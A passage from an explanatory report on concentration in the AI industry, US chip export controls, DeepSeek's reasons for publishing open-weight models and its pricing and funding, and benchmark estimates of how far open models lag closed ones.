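| Cloud companies, by AI compute, end of 2025 | Microsoft 26–37%, Google and Amazon 18–26% each | 1,400–2,850 | 3.5–7 |
| Five US frontier developers, by compute used, December 2025 | OpenAI 28%, Google DeepMind 26% | 2,200 | 4.5 |
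| OpenAI, Anthropic and six Chinese firms, by revenue, mid-2026 | Anthropic 56%, OpenAI 35% | 4,400 | 2.3 |

The term "monopoly" fits chips best. Google and Amazon have mostly reserved the chips they design for their own data centres and cloud customers, so companies that want to buy and run their own chips have had little choice but Nvidia. Manufacturing is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, including those of Nvidia's competitors, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

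Cloud computing is an oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers. The table gives a wide range because the owners also use much of their compute themselves. The higher figure counts all of Microsoft's, Amazon's and Oracle's compute and half of Google's, since Google says about half of its compute goes to its cloud business. It leaves out Meta, which had no cloud business. The lower figure adds the roughly 4 million H100-equivalents that belong to everyone else, excluding China and SpaceX, and assumes that many small companies rent out all of it. The true value is probably between the two.

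Among frontier model developers, revenue is much more concentrated than compute. Five equal companies would score 2,000 on the index, so the American developers are not far from equal in compute. Adding Chinese developers would lower the compute index to about 1,500, or moderate concentration, if six of them shared half of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate. The table exaggerates the concentration of revenue because it leaves out Google, Meta and SpaceX, whose AI income is hard to separate from their other business. But even if Google's models earned as much as OpenAI's, the revenue index would be about 3,100. These companies form an oligopoly, with two of them far ahead in sales.

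The index also assumes that the companies are independent, but often they are not. Google designs chips, owns more AI compute than anyone else and builds its own frontier models. It also rents machines to Anthropic and has increased its stake in the company. Microsoft supplies OpenAI and has bought shares in Anthropic. The seven buyers in November together acquired less than 2% of Anthropic, but a supplier that owns part of a customer has some reason to favour it over smaller rivals.

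In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to get compute and skilled workers, and for the AI companies to switch suppliers. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that it had no grounds to review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. In July it found that competition in cloud services was not working well, with Amazon and Microsoft each taking 30% to 40% of British customers' spending. Neither the US staff nor the British authority found a monopoly in frontier models.

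### Why so few companies can compete

Compute and capital are concentrated mainly because of the cost of scaling, which means improving models by training and running them with ever more compute. OpenAI's data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Because chips also improved, its computing power grew about 17-fold. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

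Even record investment doesn't last long at this pace. The $180 billion that Anthropic raised would cover four and a half years of compute at its third-quarter rate. If its spending kept growing fourfold each year, the money would run out in about a year and a half without income from customers, which a newcomer does not have. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found that the largest developers were planning projects that would cost far more than their current profits, but that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the first thing to stop them.

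Chips are also scarce. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks three inputs to an increasingly strained supply chain: the most advanced processor circuits, memory, and the packaging that joins them. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. A shortage favours companies that can commit to huge orders in advance. In April alone, Anthropic agreed large expansions with Amazon and Google. It also agreed to pay Musk's company, a direct competitor, up to $15 billion a year for all of one data centre and part of another.

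US restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China also hinder Chinese developers. Nvidia's official exports to China paused after the US government tightened the rules on the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. Chinese companies could still buy chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. On 31 May 2026, the US government began to require a licence for sales to any buyer with a Chinese parent company, wherever the buyer is, according to Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an investor's analysis.

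Huawei can't fill the gap. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as China could supply, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. Liang told investors that Chinese chips work well enough, but that the factories can't make enough of them.

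The US government could narrow this gap by allowing more exports, and by April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to sell China the more powerful H200. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. It argued for keeping the controls because, with that many chips, Chinese developers could close in on the leading American models.

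The controls thus contribute to the concentration that Liu fears. They are meant to protect American security rather than American companies' profits, but they also hold back some of those companies' strongest potential competitors. Shao and Graylin argue that the chip shortage had an unintended benefit because it forced Chinese companies to make their models efficient and to publish them so that cloud providers abroad would run them. They may be right, but efficiency does not give DeepSeek the chips to train a model of the size Liang described.

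### Rivals and the direction of travel

Companies with less compute have nevertheless overtaken the leader or come close. Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, yet it was earning considerably more than OpenAI by the following summer. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. OpenAI lost its lead in sales so quickly that its advantage in chips was evidently not permanent.

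Chinese developers have built competitive models with less compute and capital. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, at least six months before many observers, including Amodei, had expected a Chinese model to approach the best American ones, Fortune (2026) reported. On OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers a choice of many models, the share of Chinese models rose from about 20% in June 2025 to 48% a year later, according to Evli. OpenRouter's customers are probably more sensitive to price than most, which would help explain why so much use of Chinese models brings in so little revenue.

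Nvidia also has a serious rival in Google, which develops its chips with Broadcom. Shipments of Google's chips totaled 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. But the whole market has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that pace held, total shipments for the quarter were about 9 million H100-equivalents, and Google's share was a little over a fifth, about the same as at the end of 2025.

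Liu was writing about where society may be heading, so the trend matters at least as much as today's shares. In a deliberately simple projection, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their supply every year, while the world total triples. Their share would reach about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. They probably could not sustain this pace. As their share neared 100%, they could grow only as fast as the industry could make chips, and continuing to quadruple would require the world's spending on AI infrastructure to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Otherwise, their compute would have to grow more slowly, though by then the two companies might already be using most of the world's supply.

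## Why does DeepSeek publish its models, and how can it afford to?

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, publishes the company's models partly on principle and partly because he thinks openness keeps his researchers together and makes AGI more likely. He says publishing them costs DeepSeek little because hardly anyone else can run them as cheaply. DeepSeek's sales did not yet cover its research costs in 2026, when Liang and outside investors committed about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion).

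### What DeepSeek releases and what it keeps

DeepSeek has published the weights of every generation of its models from V3 to V4.1. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) gives the dates of the main releases:

| Date | Model | Licence for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | DeepSeek's own |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | MIT |
| 24 April 2026 | V4-Pro and V4-Flash (previews) | MIT |
| 31 July 2026 | V4-Flash (final) | MIT |
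| 13 August 2026 | V4-Pro (final) | MIT |
| 10 September 2026 | V4.1-Flash | MIT |

The original V3 licence allowed commercial use but banned some uses, including military ones. DeepSeek dropped those limits in March 2025, when it updated V3 and moved it to the MIT licence. DeepSeek's model card for V4 (2026) applies the MIT licence to both the published code and the weights. The same licence is also listed for the final V4-Pro (SemiAnalysis, *Inference Dashboard / Model*), the final V4-Flash (NVIDIA, *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, 2026) and V4.1-Flash (The Next Web, *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*).

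DeepSeek updated V4.1-Flash in its own app and API on 17 October, and it also published the new weights. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide for people who run the model on their own machines, recommends these weights over the September version. V4.1-Flash is the smallest model in a new family. A larger V4.1-Pro is due to follow, but DeepSeek had not released it by mid-November.

The company also explains much of its engineering. It wrote technical reports on V4 (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026) and V4.1-Flash, and it has published software, such as DeepGEMM and DeepEP, that other developers can use with their own models.

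DeepSeek keeps its training data private. The V4 model card describes the data only in general terms, as public internet text, material licensed from other companies, and questions and answers produced by DeepSeek's researchers. A small part of those questions and answers may be based on what users typed. SemiAnalysis puts the total at more than 32 trillion tokens. The code released with the weights is for running the model and does not include everything DeepSeek used to train it.

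The final V4-Flash shows how much this can matter. According to the change log, it had the same design and size as the April preview, and DeepSeek had only redone the post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Yet on DeepSeek's tests it easily beat the preview of V4-Pro, a model more than five times its size. DeepSeek did not disclose the new version's training data, the date its knowledge ends, or how the new post-training differed from the old, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI. Anyone could download the improved model, but other developers could not see how DeepSeek had improved it.

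DeepSeek also sells services that do not come with the weights. In October it opened its own search engine to developers through an API, and in November it added file reading, voice functions and a safety check. It published the code of a demonstration chat program that uses these services, but the services run on DeepSeek's own machines. Someone who downloads V4.1-Flash gets the model behind DeepSeek's app but has to build or buy much of the rest.

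### The leaked investor meeting

Most of what outsiders know about Liang's reasons comes from an online meeting he held with investors in May 2026, before DeepSeek closed its first funding round. He spoke for about two and a half hours and then took questions for about an hour. The transcript that leaked in July is about 34,000 Chinese characters long.

DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine. 刘晓洁 (2026) asked the company but got no reply before Yicai published the report, *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出*. Feng (2026), in the *South China Morning Post*, also found no official confirmation. The best evidence that the transcript is genuine is in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026), a report for the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. An institution that had invested in DeepSeek told the reporters that the meeting took place in May and that the content was authentic. The outlet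 elsewhere had also collected 52 of Liang's remarks from several sources for *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), and they closely match the transcript on openness and prices.

The wording is less certain than the main points. Huxiu, which published the text as *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), warned that it was produced with speech recognition and tidied with AI, that it didn't mark who was speaking, and that names and numbers might be wrong. In the text, Liang applies his pricing rule to "V3.2 Flash", but DeepSeek's change log lists no such model. He probably meant V4-Flash, which had come out four weeks earlier.

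Press accounts also differ on the date. 林 (2026), in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻*, placed the meeting during DeepSeek's second funding round, which began in July. That cannot be right, because Jiang had already described the meeting in June. The date matters because Liang was asking for money when he spoke. He had a reason to make openness sound affordable, although investors might not have wanted to hear that he had no plans to maximise profit.

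### Liang's reasons

Liang told the investors that DeepSeek had intended to be open from the start. He contrasted DeepSeek with Zhipu, another Chinese developer that publishes its models but seemed to him to do so under pressure. He said that he had founded DeepSeek out of goodwill towards the world, not to make money or go public, and that the first few dozen employees would not have joined if they had wanted those things.

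Liang also sees openness as a way of managing people. DeepSeek sets its staff no performance targets and tries to leave them half their working time for research they choose, so it needs another way to keep the team together. Liang calls publishing models a way of "giving up profit" (让利) to the public, which he thinks makes employees proud of their work. He said people cheered in the company's group chat when he cut one model's price to a quarter of the original. He also said a stable team was the only interest DeepSeek could not compromise on, and he was sure the core staff would achieve AGI if they stayed.

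The evidence that this works is mixed. Liang said fewer people left DeepSeek than left its competitors, and that the funding round, which gave employees share options, had greatly reduced the risk of losing them. The options suggest that he did not rely on pride alone. By September DeepSeek had lost important researchers, some of them to ByteDance and Xiaomi, according to 智通财经's *传DeepSeek聘请中信证券筹备科创板IPO 计划今年启动IPO进程* (2026). The company had about 300 employees and announced plans to hire 150 more.

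Liang's commercial argument starts from the size of the market. In the past, he said, a software company might have had a market of a few billion dollars a year, and giving the product away could have destroyed most of its income. AI might eventually account for 10% of a society's GDP. Nobody could keep that much, because other people would find ways to stop them, and a company that tried would be "discarded by history". He argued that DeepSeek should therefore limit what it takes. Even a small share would be very large, and taking less would make the company more likely to achieve AGI at all.

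This argument supports sharing the gains from AI, but a company can do that without publishing its weights. It could sell a closed model cheaply, pay high taxes or let other firms build profitable products on its API. Liang's prediction is also hard to test, because no company has yet tried to keep all the gains. Closed companies have kept a great deal so far, as the revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI shows, without being discarded. His argument is stronger as advice to a small company with many domestic competitors. DeepSeek could not have dominated the market, so it gave up little by not trying to.

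A related reason was that Liang wanted to avoid making enemies. He did not want to become the rival of any internet company, large or small, and said he would gladly help Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot AI do better. Publishing its models makes it easier for DeepSeek to help them. Tencent became DeepSeek's largest outside investor in June, and DeepSeek tuned the October version of V4.1-Flash to work well with Tencent's programming tools.

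Liang also told the investors that DeepSeek runs the same models it publishes and does not keep a better version for its own customers. The October update supports this claim, since the weights and the new version in the app have the same date. 刘晓洁 quotes him as saying that DeepSeek's strongest model will "very probably" still be open. Huxiu's summary of the transcript leaves out "probably", which makes his forecast read as a promise.

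### The ten-month rule

Liang said that publishing the weights does not affect DeepSeek's business, as long as the company accepts a limited profit. He explained that DeepSeek sets its API prices so that the income should repay, in ten months, the market price of the machines used to serve customers. He equated this with making about six times the cost.

The equation works if the machines last five years:

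60 months ÷ 10 months = 6

Each machine would bring in six times its purchase price. Liang called this a sixfold profit, but DeepSeek would have five times the price left after paying for the machine. It would still have to pay for research and training out of that, as well as electricity and staff unless Liang had already deducted them. Liang mentioned that accountants write servers off over three or five years, and with a three-year life each machine would bring in only 3.6 times its price.

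The calculation also assumes that a machine earns as much in its fifth year as in its first. If prices per token halved every year, the machine would earn 1.2 times its cost in the first year, then 0.6, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.075, for a total of about 2.3 times. DeepSeek would still get its money back in ten months, but most of the later profit would be gone. It could make up the difference by getting more tokens out of the same machine each year, as engineers like Liu do when they speed up a kernel.

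Once DeepSeek has published a model, any company with enough chips can sell access to it. Liang answered that outsiders cannot run it as efficiently. Suppose DeepSeek spends 1 yuan on equipment to produce a certain number of tokens and, under its rule, charges 6 yuan for them. An outside host with costs twenty times as high would spend 20 yuan and lose 14 at that price. Publishing the weights would hurt DeepSeek only if its prices were high enough for such a host to undercut it profitably. If DeepSeek charged a hundred times its costs, for example, the host could sell the tokens for 50 yuan, half DeepSeek's price, and still take in two and a half times what it spent.

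Twenty was Liang's example, and the argument depends heavily on the real number. At DeepSeek's price, a host's costs determine how long it needs to recover the price of its machines:

| Host's costs, compared with DeepSeek's | Time to repay the equipment |
|---|---|
| The same | 10 months |
| 3 times | 30 months |
| 6 times | 60 months |
| 20 times | 200 months |

A host can therefore make money if its costs are less than six times DeepSeek's and its machines last five years. In the same meeting, Liang estimated that Alibaba's or Tencent's costs were "several times" higher than his because they lacked DeepSeek's optimisations. If he meant three or four times, both companies could match DeepSeek's prices and still make a profit, though a smaller one. His claim that outside hosts could earn nothing would then be wrong for the companies with the most machines.

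Another reason he didn't worry about hosts was that he thought start-ups were too small to do the necessary engineering and large companies found it hard to organise, which left a "sweet point" for a company of DeepSeek's size. But DeepSeek is making that engineering easier for others. DeepSeek (2026) promised in its release note for V4.1-Flash to work with open-source developers on software for running the model, and invited anyone planning to deploy it on 2,000 chips to contact the company. Each tool DeepSeek publishes should bring other hosts' costs closer to its own.

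Liang said that if DeepSeek doubled its prices, customers would use about as many tokens as before and its income would nearly double. The price in the example would rise to 12 yuan, which a host that spends 20 still couldn't match without losing money, so competition from such hosts cannot explain why DeepSeek charges no more than six times its costs. Either Liang is deliberately keeping prices down, as he says, or he has underestimated how many customers would switch to a different Chinese model. He also had no plans to cut prices much further, because he thought everyone could already afford them and lower prices would hardly increase use.

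His rule ties prices to the cost of equipment, so a larger model can cost more. DeepSeek described its September prices as a reduction. Doets (2026), in *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, lists them as $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens off-peak, and DeepSeek charges double at peak times. At the end of July, before DeepSeek introduced peak rates, V4-Flash cost $0.14 and $0.28, according to DeepLearning.AI. Developers who moved from V4-Flash to V4.1-Flash, the next small model, therefore paid at least twice as much for output as in July, although they got a better model with almost twice as many parameters.

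### Paying for the research

Sales of API access were still modest in May. Liang hoped for several hundred million dollars from business customers in 2026 and thought the company might be close to a net profit the year after. According to Huxiu's summary, he said revenue of $1 billion a year would cover all of DeepSeek's costs, including research. Under the ten-month rule, a machine earns 1.2 times its price each year, so to earn $1 billion DeepSeek would need about $830 million worth of machines serving customers, plus more for research and training.

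Liang said that DeepSeek had no sales staff or customer service for its API and needed only a handful of employees to maintain it, because users came on their own. He thought that if AI stopped improving, the company could put all its effort into the API and earn enough to support a stock market listing. But he had no intention of doing so soon, and regarded consumer and business products as by-products of the work on AGI.

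For its first three years, DeepSeek took no outside investment and relied on money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund that Liang also founded. He turned investors away because he expected them to interfere and push for quick profits and a stock market listing, according to 投资界's *就等梁文锋敲钟了* (2026). In April 2026 he changed his mind, and by June DeepSeek had raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.5 billion).

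Liang put in about 20 billion yuan himself. Tencent invested about 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL and an affiliated fund about 5 billion. The internet companies NetEase and JD.com and the investment firms IDG Capital and Monolith each contributed about 3 billion, according to 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026). Two smaller investment firms added 1.5 billion each, and China's national AI investment fund a little under 1 billion. Jiang's source valued the company at about 400 billion yuan after the round. Three listed companies later disclosed small indirect stakes, and 刘晓洁 reports a valuation estimate of 325 to 351 billion based on those filings.

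The terms gave the investors very little power. Most of them put their money into partnerships that Liang manages, which then invested in DeepSeek, so they have no votes, according to 字母榜's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* (2026). They also cannot sell for five years. The state fund does have votes, but its investment would have bought only about 0.25% of a company worth 400 billion yuan. Bloomberg estimated Liang's stake at about 78%.

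One Chinese investor told 刘晓洁 that DeepSeek was among the most capable AI companies in the world, but declined to invest because the company had disclosed too little about how it would make money and how investors could sell their shares.

A second round followed almost at once. In mid-July, *DeepSeek IPO looms as it chases a $71bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company was seeking a valuation of $71 billion, up from about $50 billion six weeks earlier. By 9 September, according to 智通财经, DeepSeek had nearly finished raising another 50 billion yuan, at a valuation of 500 billion yuan before the new money. The new investors included Boyu Capital, an investment firm linked to the chipmaker SMIC, and funds owned by the city of Hefei. Tencent and CATL invested again. DeepSeek wanted the money for computing infrastructure, model development, and hiring and keeping staff.

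Together, the two rounds are about a twelfth of what Anthropic raised between May and November. Liang estimates that even the whole first round could not pay for a model as large as the biggest American ones. So the money lets DeepSeek keep giving its models away for some years, but not compete on equal terms with its richest rivals.

DeepSeek is also preparing to list on the STAR Market, the Shanghai stock exchange's board for technology companies. It plans to apply at the end of 2026 or early in 2027 and to start trading in 2027, according to 字母榜. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026) cited a Reuters report that DeepSeek had chosen CITIC Securities for the listing. 金融界 added that CITIC had begun examining the company, but the two had not yet signed the formal agreement that precedes a Chinese listing.

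On 17 June the exchange had opened the board to companies that develop large AI models but have no profits and little revenue. Applicants must show that their technology is advanced and widely used. Among other things, they must disclose how often people use their models and where they rank in downloads on the main developer sites. A company that publishes its weights under a free licence will naturally do well on downloads, so openness could help DeepSeek raise money from the public.

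### Liang and Liu compared

Liang told the investors that nobody had written down DeepSeek's vision and that each employee might understand it differently. Liu's essay can be read as one employee's version. Both men want powerful AI that everyone can afford, and they count low cost as part of openness. Liang said his staff care about low cost because they are ordinary people who know what it is like to pay for such things.

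Liu's reason for staying at DeepSeek also supports Liang's theory about staff. He is only one example, and money mattered to him too, but he is the kind of engineer competitors would like to hire.

Liu and Liang disagree about whether an AI monopoly could last, though neither has said so. Liu fears that a few companies could take control of AI and keep it, while Liang thinks any company that tried would fail. If Liang is right, the *Cyberpunk 2077* future could not last, and the world would not need DeepSeek to prevent it.

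Liang is also much more relaxed than Liu about having only a few developers. He thought China had too many companies building the same kind of model, and that two large and two small might be enough. He expected competition among them to keep prices low, and flatly rejected the idea that model developers could take most of the profits from AI. He described OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as strong and efficient, and showed none of Liu's hostility towards Anthropic.

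Many of the benefits Liang gets from openness are unrelated to Liu's worries about society. Publishing models brings in users without a sales department, makes it easier to work with companies such as Tencent, and helps with recruitment. Liang hopes that thousands of start-ups will build their products on DeepSeek's models, which would help the start-ups and make DeepSeek harder to replace. Research into more efficient models would benefit DeepSeek even if it published nothing, because a company short of chips can train a larger model when training needs less computing power.

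Liu's and Liang's reasons for publishing models could conflict if DeepSeek were able to charge much more. Liu wants the best AI to be open however much it could earn. By Liang's arithmetic, a company that charges six times its costs gives up little by publishing its models, but one that wants to charge a hundred times its costs gives up a lot. If DeepSeek built a model so good that customers would pay the higher price, publishing it would mean losing most of that income.

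## How far behind the best closed models are open ones?

Most measurements in 2026 put the best open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed models on sale. The gap was wider on tests that developers could not see in advance, and probably wider still against closed models that companies had built but not released.

Liu's remedy depends on this gap being small. If open models trail badly, publishing them only gives people free access to the "very feeble" AI he warns about. How much a lag matters also depends on the use. Someone drafting letters may never notice a six-month delay, but a programmer bidding for work against rivals with the newest model might. Liu was writing about people trying to rise in society, who often compete with someone better equipped.

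### Measuring the lag

Researchers give many models the same benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, and combine each model's results into one score. They then look up when a closed model first reached the score that an open model has now. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes this as a formula:

gap = D − T

D is the open model's release date, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high.

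On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K2.6, for example, scores 151.60. It was released on 20 April 2026 and beats OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 and scores 150.00. The first closed model to pass 151.60 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, with 153.45. Kimi K2.6 came out 153 days later, so it was about five months behind at release.

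The lag then grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so Epoch AI calculated it for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and took the average. It also allowed for uncertainty in the scores. The plausible range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, so the model may be as good as some that score higher. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times with random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag was four months by this lenient rule, and six months when the open model had to have the higher score outright.

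A lag in months doesn't show how much better the closed models are. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, the best closed model, GPT-5.4 Pro, was about 6 points ahead. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the difference grew to almost 8 points, although the lag had grown by only three days. When the best models improve quickly, the same lag in months leaves users of open models further behind in capability. The average difference in early 2026 was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

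### Why benchmarks can flatter open models

Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, and the benchmark's questions sometimes end up in the training data. Epoch AI points to evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because developers of open models tune more aggressively to public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

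Easy tests also hide differences. If two models solve nearly every problem, their scores will be close even if one is much better at harder work.

Every estimate also leaves out models that only their developers can test. Epoch AI notes that closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Anthropic, for example, at first gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. In July the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI, published results for ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports scores of 57% for Mythos Preview, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2, then probably the best open-weight model. Comparing GLM-5.2 only with GPT-5.5 would have shown little more than half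 of its gap to Mythos Preview.

### Why the estimates for DeepSeek range from three months to two years

DeepSeek's technical report on V4 put the model "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier. Chris McGuire, who quotes this estimate in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), adds that other estimates gave the United States a lead of about seven months over China. CAISI (2026) tested the April preview of V4-Pro and found it about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5.

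CAISI uses a method from school testing called item response theory, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. Here the students are models and the questions are benchmark tasks. The chance that a model solves a task depends on the difference between the two:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a difference of 460 points:

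10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14

If V4-Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5's odds are therefore about 14 to 1, or a 93% chance.

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement with DeepSeek. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, V4-Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. It also did well on some of CAISI's public tests, scoring 90% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 96% for GPT-5.5. But it did much worse on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a set of abstract puzzles that the organisers mostly keep secret, V4-Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

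CAISI is part of a government that regards China as a rival, which is a reason to check its methods. But it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to make sure it was running the model properly.

The gap also depended on the test when the UK's AI Security Institute measured it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. On the short tasks, V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On a simulated company network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of cyber ability even when new. Long tasks require a model to plan and recover from mistakes over many steps, so short tests can overstate its ability.

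Liang gave much longer estimates in the leaked investor meeting. In the excerpts from 凤凰网科技, he said DeepSeek might be 12 months behind the United States, then 12 to 18, then "or 6 to 12", and finally summed up the gap as two years. He hoped to cut it to six months, then three, and even to overtake the Americans in some areas. These figures are too imprecise to compare with a benchmark result because Liang did not say which models or abilities he meant.

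He may have been comparing what each side could build rather than how their current models scored. A benchmark lag does not measure DeepSeek's shortage of compute, which he had reason to stress while raising money. In the same meeting, he said Chinese models might be able to replace foreign ones within China that year. That would be hard to believe if they were two years behind, unless he meant for everyday use.

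### Is the gap closing?

Later open models came closer to the American frontier on some tests, but there is no clear trend. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from the previous December. That is a lag of six months, compared with eight for V4-Pro. But GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, a private test, which was no better than V4-Pro. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

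UK AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. But on Epoch AI's general index, the average lag grew from three months in the period from January 2023 to October 2025 to four months in early 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

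The lags estimated in autumn were no shorter. Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its research on the subject, reports that in September open models were about seven months behind on a test of whether AI can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs. The best score on that test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, so a seven-month lag could mean a large difference in what a model can do.

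McGuire thinks the gap may be widening because American companies use AI to speed up work on their next models. If so, the companies with the best AI would improve faster than everyone else, much like the people at the top in Liu's closed loop. The benchmark figures don't yet show the gap widening, but they leave out the unreleased models that a company would use for this work.

### The models of late 2026

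Open models did much better on general benchmarks in late 2026 than on some difficult professional work. The table compares results on *DAYJOB*, Surge AI's test of tax work, with the September version of the general index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index scores for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 come from a copy of Artificial Analysis's announcement in the newsletter The Code.

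| Model | Weights | General index | Tax tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Closed | – | 10.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 53 | 9.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 53 | 4.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | – | 3.2% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 44 | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 44 | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (August) | Open | 36 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (October) | Open | – | 1.2% |

An attempt at a tax task passes only if it scores at least 95% on the marking scheme, so even the best models usually fail. The differences among the open models are too small to mean much, since 1.2% is three passes in every 250 attempts. But Sonnet 5.5 passed nine times as often as V4.1-Flash, the best DeepSeek model on the list. A firm that needs AI for this kind of work has good reason to pay for a closed model.

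Changing the tests also made Kimi K3 look further behind. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put it within three points of Claude Fable 5, at about a third of the cost per task. By September, the company had made one set of tasks harder and added another with private questions, and the gap was six points. Fable 5's lead over the closed GPT-5.6 Sol also grew, from one point to three, so the new tests exposed weaknesses in a closed model too.

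Kimi K3 was much further behind in cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between steps 28 and 29 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, which is the most serious kind of break-in. The strongest models did so in 20 of 41 cases on average.

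DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash is most competitive on price. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, a survey of new open models, found that the October version dominated a comparison of performance and cost on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering by agents. DeepSeek was not the only company publishing strong open models, and the top one on the Artificial Analysis index that month was Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

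Western companies also released new open models, but the strongest open models were still Chinese. Brand and Lambert called Beam, from the American start-up Reflection, the strongest American open model with a permissive licence, though not the smartest open model available. They ranked it second only to GPT-6 Astra for how few tokens it needed to finish its work. Nvidia published a new version of its mid-sized Nemotron model, which can run on a powerful laptop, and released most of the model's training data.

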